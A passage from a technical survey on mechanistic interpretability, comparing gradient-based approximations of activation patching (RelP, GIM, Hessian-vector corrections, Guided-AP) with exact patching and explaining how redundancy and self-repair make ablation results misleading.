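| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The fixed denominator gives the right answer when the patch rotates the residual stream without changing its length, even if the rotation is large, but not when the patch changes only the length, a case the ordinary gradient handles correctly. Swapping between two similar natural prompts should usually resemble the middle row more than the last row, but replacing a large part of the stream with zeros may not.

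### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined this rule with others from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP traces a network's output back to its inputs while trying to keep the total contribution the same from one layer to the next. RelP (relevance patching) uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

effect(*c*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ρ_c

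The rules in their experiments were:

- **LayerNorm:** hold the denominator fixed.
- **Activation function in an MLP:** GELU, a common choice, multiplies its input *x* by a number Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. Hold Φ(*x*) fixed, so that the slope becomes the output divided by the input.
- **Gated MLP:** some newer models multiply two vectors inside each MLP. Send half the usual gradient to each.
- **Linear layers and attention:** use ordinary gradients.

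RelP's activation rule replaces the tangent to the curve with a straight line through the origin. If a neuron's input falls from 2 to 0, GELU's output falls by 1.95, which the rule predicts exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 2.17. But if the input rises from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.00, while the rule predicts a rise of 0.09 and the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.34. RelP gets the direction right here but misses nearly all of the effect, so it doesn't fix saturation in general. It also doesn't fix saturation in attention.

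Like attribution patching (AtP), RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in which the two names were swapped. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with exact patching, with AtP first.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
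|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
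| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

RelP did better in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The largest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found AtP unreliable. Gains for attention were mostly small, as expected, because the attention rule had not changed. Agreement was clearly worst in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

This is the most direct evidence that changing the backward rule can bring scores closer to the patching effect. However, a Pearson correlation stays the same if every score doubles, so it doesn't show that the scores are the right size. The test also covered only one task and did not score individual edges.

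A second experiment used circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits' components were either single neurons or "features", which are directions that a separately trained network finds in the model's activations. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful when the components were neurons. RelP needed much less computation, but a user has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

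### GIM and redundant attention

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) addresses a different problem with the ordinary gradient. When two attended tokens carry the same information, the gradient and the exact effect are both close to zero for either token's score alone. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* proposes estimating the effect of changing such scores together.

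GIM keeps the model's forward pass and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the softmax, then uses these more even weights to calculate the softmax gradient.
- It holds the LayerNorm denominator fixed.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, or the two vectors in a gated MLP.

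To illustrate the first change, suppose three tokens have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0. Each unit of attention weight on the first two tokens adds 2 to the metric, and weight on the third adds nothing. The clean weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the third token's larger weight keeps the gradient from vanishing.

| Change in the metric | First score lowered to 0 | First two scores lowered to 0 |
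|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.017 | −0.649 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.036 | −0.072 |
| Gradient with temperature 2 | −0.237 | −0.475 |

The new rule is much more accurate for the joint change but much less accurate for a change to a single score. The single-score error is intended, because the rule estimates a different causal effect from the one activation patching measures.

The halving rule corrects for counting a change twice. If a query is 4*x* and a key is 5*x*, their product is 20*x*². Lowering *x* from 3 to 0 reduces the product by 180, but the gradient predicts 360. Halving gives the right answer here because *x* affects both factors. When a patch changes only the query, as patching an edge into a query does, the product is linear in that change and the ordinary gradient is already exact, so halving makes the estimate half the correct size. Halving also compounds across layers,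 so the estimated effect of a change that reaches the output only through the values of three successive attention layers shrinks to an eighth.

GIM's developers acknowledge both problems. They call the halving rule an oversimplification and say their assumption that a patch always affects all the interacting attention scores may not hold.

They found the redundancy that GIM is meant to address, in which ablating the two largest scores together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The average number of such cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across their models and datasets. In these cases, the softened gradient followed the joint effect more closely than the ordinary gradient did.

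But the softmax change seems to contribute least to GIM's performance. The researchers removed one change at a time and measured how well GIM identified important input tokens. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B, replacing the top-ranked tokens lowered the model's output by an average of 0.59 with full GIM, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed denominator and 0.09 without halving. In the other models and datasets, removing the softmax change often made little difference and sometimes helped. The researchers did not repeat the test on edges, because they assumed that the results would carry over to circuits, which use the same backward pass.

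To find circuits, GIM uses its modified gradient in EAP, so it still needs two forward passes and one backward pass, plus a small overhead. In tests on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, GIM's circuits preserved more of the behaviour on average than EAP-IG's when the ranking used signed scores, and about as much when it used absolute scores. The GIM paper did not compare its edge scores with exact patching. Zhang and Wang made that comparison for single heads and found that GIM's errors were larger than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

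### Choosing edges or measuring effects

GIM's results are consistent with each other because testing a circuit means ablating thousands of edges together. Ranking edges by their exact individual effects can drop redundant edges that a score including their joint effect may keep. This is a reason to expect some methods to find better circuits than exact patching does, as EAP-IG with KL divergence did on hypernymy.

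Scores from these methods should not be reported as measurements. If a GIM score is ten times an edge's patching effect, the edge may matter jointly with others, or GIM's backward rule may be wrong for that edge, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. EAP-IG has a milder version of this problem because it also divides joint effects among components. RelP has the best evidence of agreement with individual effects, but its fixed denominator and activation rule are approximations whose errors depend on the patch.

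The choice of method also changes which components look important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' component scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one. If both rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with exact patching, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. So on a typical example, at least one method has a correlation below 0.9 with exact patching, and we would have to run exact patching to find out which.

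## How large the gradient's error is, and how to predict and correct it

An estimate's error is the measured patching effect minus the estimate. These errors have patterns, which researchers have tried to use to correct estimates without measuring every component. They calculate the largest term that the gradient leaves out, or measure a few components and infer the errors of the rest.

### The second-order term

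Let *a* be a component's clean activation and δ the change that the patch makes to it. The Taylor expansion behind attribution patching gives

error = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

where *H* is again the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term grows with the square of the change and the remainder roughly with the cube. If the second derivatives change at a rate of at most *L* along the way from clean to corrupted, the remainder is at most *L*‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change.

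Suppose the metric is *M*(*a*) = *a* − 0.4*a*², and a patch moves *a* from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 1.0. The true effect is 0.6, so the error is −0.4. The second derivative is −0.8, so the second-order term is ½ × (−0.8) × 1² = −0.4, which equals the whole error because *M* is quadratic.

Zhang and Wang turn the second-order term into a warning sign by dividing its size by the size of the estimate:

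reliability score = |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2 |estimate|)

The score in the example is 0.4, so the estimate is off by 40% of its own value. Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. At a score of 1, the missing term is as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

The slope halfway between the two activations, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, also gives the right answer here. *Whose Effect Is It?* takes gradients at this midpoint for its first-order analysis. But moving one component to its midpoint while keeping everything else clean takes a separate forward pass, which could instead be used to measure the effect exactly. The second-order term avoids this extra pass because it needs only the clean run.

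### Which nonlinearity causes the error

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from the later layers. They tested this on MLP neurons by patching each neuron's input *z*, before the activation function *f*. The second derivative of the metric was 2 to 66 times larger than that of *f*, depending on the model, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½*f*″(*z*)δ² gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

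This comparison is weaker than it looks. If *m* is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives its second derivative with respect to *z* as

*m*″ · *f*′(*z*)² + *m*′ · *f*″(*z*)

The local correction leaves out the factor *m*′, which is how strongly the metric responds to the neuron's output. This factor differs between neurons and can be negative, so the correction would fail even if all the later layers were linear.

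Another of their results suggests that most of a neuron's error comes from its own activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons patched before the function and 4.3% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. The true effect is the same in both places, so patching after the function, as Kramár and colleagues advise, seems to avoid most of the error. The argument fits attention heads better, because Zhang and Wang patch these at their outputs, after the softmax, so any curvature must come from later in the model.

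Nanda thought LayerNorm was the most likely cause of the poor estimates on the residual stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing it from GPT-2 Small. They replaced each normalisation with a fixed scaling, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On 480 IOI prompts, attribution patching of the residual stream was no more accurate in the resulting model than in one fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). They conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit the method.

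### Adding the missing term

The Hessian of an activation with 1,000 numbers has a million entries, but the correction needs only the product *H*δ, known as a Hessian-vector product (HVP). A program can compute it without building the matrix:

1. Back-propagate from the metric to get the gradient *g* at the component, and keep the record of this calculation.
2. Multiply *g* by δ, which gives the ordinary estimate.
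3. Back-propagate from this estimate, treating δ as a constant. The result is *H*δ.
4. Take the dot product with δ, halve it and add it to the estimate.

In the one-variable example, *g* is 1 − 0.8*a*. Differentiating it again gives −0.8, and the corrected estimate is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

When the change is large, the remainder can exceed the correction term, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into *K* equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each one. This divides the bound on the remainder by *K*², so five steps make the bound 25 times smaller. The attention weight from the earlier sigmoid example shows why this can matter. The table gives the change in that weight when a patch moves the score difference *d*.

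| Patch | Gradient alone | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* from 6 to −1 | −0.017 | −0.077 | −0.755 | −0.729 |
| *d* from −1 to 6 | +1.376 | +3.602 | +0.762 | +0.729 |

In the first row, the curve is so flat at the starting point that even its second derivative is tiny, so one step recovers little of the effect. The reliability score of 3.5 still correctly indicates a problem. In the second row, the curve bends upwards at the start and flattens later, so one step extrapolates the early bend too far and makes the estimate worse. Five steps give a close estimate in both cases.

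### Per-head errors in models of up to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with exact patching in five model families, using the log probability of the correct next token as the metric. They swapped the names in IOI prompts and replaced one token with a random one in Greater-Than and factual recall prompts. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. For the integrated gradients column, they used ten steps and interpolated one head's activation at a time.

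| Model | Task | Gradient alone | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M | Greater-Than | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 | 39.65 |
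| Pythia-410M | factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | factual recall | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 | 63.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 | 25.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Greater-Than | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
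| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-Than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – | 21.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | 89.50 |

The correction works well on IOI in most models. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduce the error from 19.78% to 3.54%. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error because the activations change so much that the estimate overshoots, as in the second row of the sigmoid table. With three or more steps, the estimate is more accurate than the gradient alone.

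On factual recall, the correction barely helps. Five steps leave an error of 48.69% in Llama-3.1-8B and 56.93% in Gemma-2-9B, hardly better than one step. In the three smaller models, five-step HVP and integrated gradients differ by at most half a percentage point, but both differ from exact patching by 32–64%. With enough steps, both methods should converge on the exact effect, so either the metric changes too abruptly for five or ten steps to capture, or the estimates and the reference measure slightly different interventions.

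The paper's most impressive error reductions, 72–90% for attention heads, are medians over all heads. In Gemma-2-2B, one step lowers the median head's error from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the top five heads on factual recall still have an error of 43.16%. For more natural changes to the prompt, such as swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the correction also reduced the average error over all heads, by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

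GIM also does badly on the most important heads but better on typical ones. In Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

### What the reliability score catches

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were bad. At these rates, only about 3% of the unflagged estimates would be bad, so the score is better at identifying good estimates than bad ones. The score was much more accurate when they excluded the quarter of components whose activations changed least.

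On IOI in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching ranked L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from 0) 27th, although it was seventh by measured effect. Its measured effect was 0.765, but the gradient estimate was 0.174. One HVP step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. With the correction, the top 20 heads by estimate were the same 20 as by measured effect. Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate token head, but they also swap the roles of a name mover and a negative name mover that Wang and colleagues identified, so this label needs checking.

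The correction hardly changes the overall ranking, with a Kendall's τ on this task of 0.568 before and 0.567 after. The gains come from a few heads near the cutoff, and more steps can help rank these heads. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, the share of the true top five heads that appeared in the estimated top five rose from 70.1% to 72.5% with one step and to 83.2% with five.

Zhang and Wang propose scoring all components, then correcting only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the gain with a reported 28% of the computation. But the score already contains the second-order term, so computing it takes nearly all the computation needed for the one-step correction. Selection saves computation only if the next step is more compute-intensive, such as a multi-step correction or an exact measurement. A higher threshold of 0.3 also loses much of the benefit, with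 selective correction lowering the median error by only 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B.

### One component at a time, or all at once

For the models with 8 billion or more parameters, Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction, against their estimate of 25 GPU-days for per-head integrated gradients. That estimate is a poor baseline because per-head integrated gradients need more than ten times as much computation as exact patching, the measurement they approximate. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes for each prompt, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes.

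The same objection applies to HVP unless one calculation can serve many components. Zhang and Wang say it can. They multiply the Hessian by the changes of all components together, then read each component's correction from its own entries in the result. However, those entries also include interactions with the other components. Suppose the metric is *x* + *y* − *xy*, and patching changes each of *x* and *y* from 0 to 1. Patching *x* alone has an effect of 1, which the gradient estimates correctly. The joint product has entries of −1 and −1, so the correction for *x* is −0.5, which changes the estimate from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the Hessian by the change in *x* alone gives the right correction, 0.

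An uncontaminated correction therefore needs a separate product for each component, which takes more computation than patching each component exactly. Multi-step corrections take even more, because each intermediate activation needs its own forward pass.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

A few exact measurements might show how to correct the remaining estimates. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) tried the simplest correction, multiplying every estimate by the same number. The test used a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, with 32 components defined by layer and token position. Large patches saturated the model, so attribution patching consistently overestimated their effects. The uncorrected estimates explained 81.8% of the variation in the effects of new interventions, and rescaling raised this to 96.0%. Eight exact measurements were enough to reach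 94.8%.

Multiplying every estimate by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how well the estimates correlate with the true effects, so neither correction can help when the two are unrelated. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found almost no correlation between them in π0.5, a robot-control model, so neither correction would work there.

Zhang and colleagues, who include both developers of the HVP correction, use a shift. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the tendency of errors on a single prompt to share a sign. For one layer of MLP neurons, it works as follows:

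1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate into eight equal groups, and draw eight at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and find their median error.
4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons that remain unmeasured.

Suppose five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.40. The median is −0.02, so an unmeasured estimate of 0.05 is corrected to 0.03. The mean is +0.064 because of one unusual neuron, and adding the mean would move most estimates in the wrong direction. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

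The correction depends on a random sample. When the researchers measured only the neurons with the largest estimates and shifted the rest by those neurons' median error, the overall error rose in eight of the nine combinations. It nearly doubled on IOI and subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B. The errors also don't always share a sign; in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of them did so in only about half of the cases.

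### Results on models with 9 to 32 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues tested three layers of each model, with 14,336 to 25,600 neurons per layer. The alternative to Guided-AP was to spend the same computing time on exact checks of the largest estimates and leave the others uncorrected. The error in the table is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects. The reduction is in average absolute error. The last column shows how many exact checks per layer would bring the error down to 1% without Guided-AP.

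| Model | Task | Prompts | Error with Guided-AP | Reduction compared with checks alone | Checks alone for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | IOI | 100 | 0.94% | 17.4% | 2,416 |
| Gemma-2-9B | factual recall | 100 | 1.20% | 26.2% | 5,664 |
| Gemma-2-9B | subject–verb agreement | 100 | 0.71% | 19.9% | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | IOI | 52 | 1.34% | 24.0% | 8,016 |
| Qwen3-14B | factual recall | 56 | 0.57% | 12.3% | 0 |
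| Qwen3-14B | subject–verb agreement | 53 | 0.58% | 10.9% | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | IOI | 10 | 1.09% | 17.3% | 6,016 |
| Qwen3-32B | factual recall | 31 | 1.09% | 17.5% | 6,736 |
| Qwen3-32B | subject–verb agreement | 40 | 0.66% | 13.7% | 16 |

Guided-AP lowered the error in every row with only 256 measurements, but whether it saves time depends on the accuracy a researcher wants. IOI in Gemma-2-9B was the only one of the nine rows where it both got below 1% error and was faster than checks alone, taking 2.1 seconds per layer instead of 16.4. On factual recall it missed the 1% target, and on subject–verb agreement 32 checks alone met the target in a third of the time. Guided-AP does better under a looser comparison, where the target is the error it reached rather than 1%. In Qwen3-32B, checks alone took 6 to 15 times as long to reach that error.

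These errors are much smaller than the per-head errors above, partly because they are totals over thousands of neurons, most of which have tiny effects. Plain attribution patching was already within 2% on Gemma-2-9B. Guided-AP mostly improves the estimates of these small effects, since checks alone find nearly all of the most important neurons. The effects are so small that rounding matters. When the researchers recalculated the last step of the reference measurements in 64-bit precision, the reductions in error shrank to between 4% and 23%.

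### Reusing errors across prompts

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts. A second version of Guided-AP used 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts to find each head's average error. It then used that error to correct the gradient's estimate of the head's average effect on 100 new prompts, without any further exact measurements. The table shows how the correction changed the error in these averages.

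| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | +5% | +52% |
| Factual recall | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | −19% | −25% |

The gains on factual recall are large, especially since the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. The gains on subject–verb agreement could be due to chance. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction clearly did harm. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 shrinks it to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 overshoots by 0.15. Zhang and colleagues suspect that biased sampling caused the harm. They measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's sample could consist mainly of prompts on which its estimate, and perhaps its error, was unusual.

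They also used past errors to choose which heads to check on new prompts, but this increased the error more often. In a projection for 10,000 prompts with 16 checks each, the learned choice reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B, compared with checking the largest estimates using the same total compute. It raised the error on IOI by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, and on factual recall by 18–20% in both models. For 1,000 prompts, the learned choice was clearly better in none of the 120 comparisons, and checking the largest estimates was clearly better in 108, because the learned choice had not yet saved enough compute to make up for the initial measurements.

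A second-derivative variant multiplies the Hessian by the changes of all heads at once, with a random sign on each change, so that interactions between heads tend to average out over repeated products. With 128 checks per prompt, this signal reduced the error on factual recall by 31% in Qwen3-8B and 35% in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas learning from exact measurements made almost no difference.

### Second derivatives against a few measurements

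Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of correction on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B. HVP corrected the 256 largest neuron estimates, and Guided-AP made 256 exact measurements. Times are per layer.

| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual recall error | Factual recall time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 s | 1.828% | 0.28 s |
| Checks of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 s | 1.725% | 1.29 s |
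| One-step HVP | 1.321% | 18.69 s | 1.758% | 18.70 s |
| Five-step HVP | 1.313% | 169.23 s | 1.757% | 169.15 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 s | 1.230% | 1.30 s |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 125.24 s | 0% | 53.43 s |

The error column favours Guided-AP because HVP corrected only 256 neurons, and even exact values for the largest 256 would have reduced the total error only slightly. Five-step HVP also took longer on 256 neurons than exact patching took on all 14,336. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact checks. The program ran the products one by one and the checks in batches, so better code could narrow the gap, but a product would still require more computation than a forward pass.

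Exact patching is therefore the better correction for a few heads or neurons with doubtful estimates. Guided-AP is worth adding when a researcher needs accurate effect sizes for thousands of components on one prompt, or average effects over thousands of prompts, and can first test the correction on a few prompts.

Both corrections aim to reproduce the effect of patching one component while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that a circuit can be unfaithful even when the errors in these separate estimates are small. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), even an exact measurement of one component's effect includes its interactions with others, so a perfect correction would include them too.

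## When exact ablation misleads

Exact patching has no approximation error, but it measures only how the metric changes when one component takes a particular replacement value and the later layers respond. Researchers usually want to know whether the component contributes to the model's behavior when nothing is patched. A component can contribute a lot to that behavior and still have a patching effect of zero.

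### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose either of two components can produce a behaviour alone. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when a component has its clean value and 0 when it has its corrupted value, and let the metric be

*M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

On the clean run, *a* = *b* = 1 and *M* is 1. Corrupting either component alone leaves *M* at 1, but corrupting both lowers it to 0. The gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which is 0 on the clean run. Attribution patching and exact patching therefore both give each component a score of 0, and both methods miss both components. The table gives each score.

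| Method | Score for *a* | Score for *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact noising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient at the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient averaged along the joint path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Changing both components has an effect of 1, and only the scores in the last row add up to that. If *a* and *b* move together from 1 to 0, the slope for each rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages a half. Five EAP-IG steps would give 0.4 instead. Multiplying the Hessian by both changes together also gives each component a half, because the result includes their interaction.

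The formula is only an illustration. Researchers do not appear to have used it to explain benchmark results, such as the cases where EAP-IG found better circuits than exact patching. Those results may have other explanations, such as circuits leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), redundancy is common in neural networks, and ablation-based methods probably miss many more components than researchers expect. The paper also describes preemption, where a main cause acts and a backup would act only if the main cause were absent. Ablation can then detect the backup only when the main cause is absent. If the backup compensates completely, removing the main cause changes nothing, so single ablations miss both.

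Searching with both noising and denoising helps in simple cases, because noising finds inputs that are all needed (an AND gate) and denoising finds inputs that are each sufficient (an OR gate). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds "ADDER" gates, whose inputs contribute separately and which both methods recover. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares the circuits found by the two methods to tell the gate types apart. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour with only one input from each OR gate, but a complete account must include every input.

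Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

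Both directions can fail together when the gates are nested. Suppose a behaviour needs either *a* and *b* together or *c* and *d* together:

*M* = 1 − (1 − *ab*)(1 − *cd*)

Corrupting one component in the clean run leaves the other pair intact, and restoring one in the corrupted run completes neither pair. All four components therefore score 0 in both directions, and their gradients are also 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs. Averaging the gradient along a path that changes all four components together between the two runs gives each component a quarter of the total effect.

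### Later layers that compensate

In real models, redundancy often takes the form of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated one. For example, Wang and colleagues found reserve heads, which they call "backup name movers", in the IOI circuit.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls after ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation should also disrupt the later layers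 that use the missing output.

The later layers responded in two ways. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation.

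Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model shows similar backup behavior but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

The two kinds of response have different implications for a circuit. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit and a later layer always removes 70% of that contribution. Ablating the first layer lowers the logit by 0.3. Suppose instead that the later layer does nothing until the ablation, and then adds 0.7. Ablation again lowers the logit by 0.3. But on the clean run, the first layer's net contribution is 0.3 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare what the later layer contributes before and after the ablation.

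*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete on average, but it varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

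Part of the effect does not come from other components at all. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If LayerNorm's denominator changes from *S* to *S*′, and no later component responds, the logit changes by

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

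Some of the remaining self-repair comes from small groups of MLP neurons. In one test, a head near the end of Llama-7B was ablated and the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer were examined. On more than 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. No neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't switch off self-repair by removing a fixed set of neurons.

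On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing is ablated. They also start copying names when given the regular name movers' usual input. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to a shared signal that a name is needed, and that the regular name movers, which come earlier, usually remove this signal after acting.

Adjacent layers can also counteract each other in undisturbed runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers' vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the vectors opposed each other less and sometimes pointed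 in partly the same direction. The researchers warn that removing the whole contribution creates an unnatural state, and that this alignment may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so results from GPT-2 may not show how much neighbouring layers offset each other in newer models.

Self-repair does less damage to circuit discovery than one might expect from these numbers. If later layers restore 70% of a head's effect, the remaining 30% can still be large compared with the effects of most heads. Rushing and Nanda also point out that a circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. The risk of missing a component is greatest near the cutoff and on narrow tasks where later layers happen to compensate completely. They recommend freezing LayerNorm during ablation and avoiding zero ablation, or using path patching to change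 fewer routes at once.

### What the replacement brings with it

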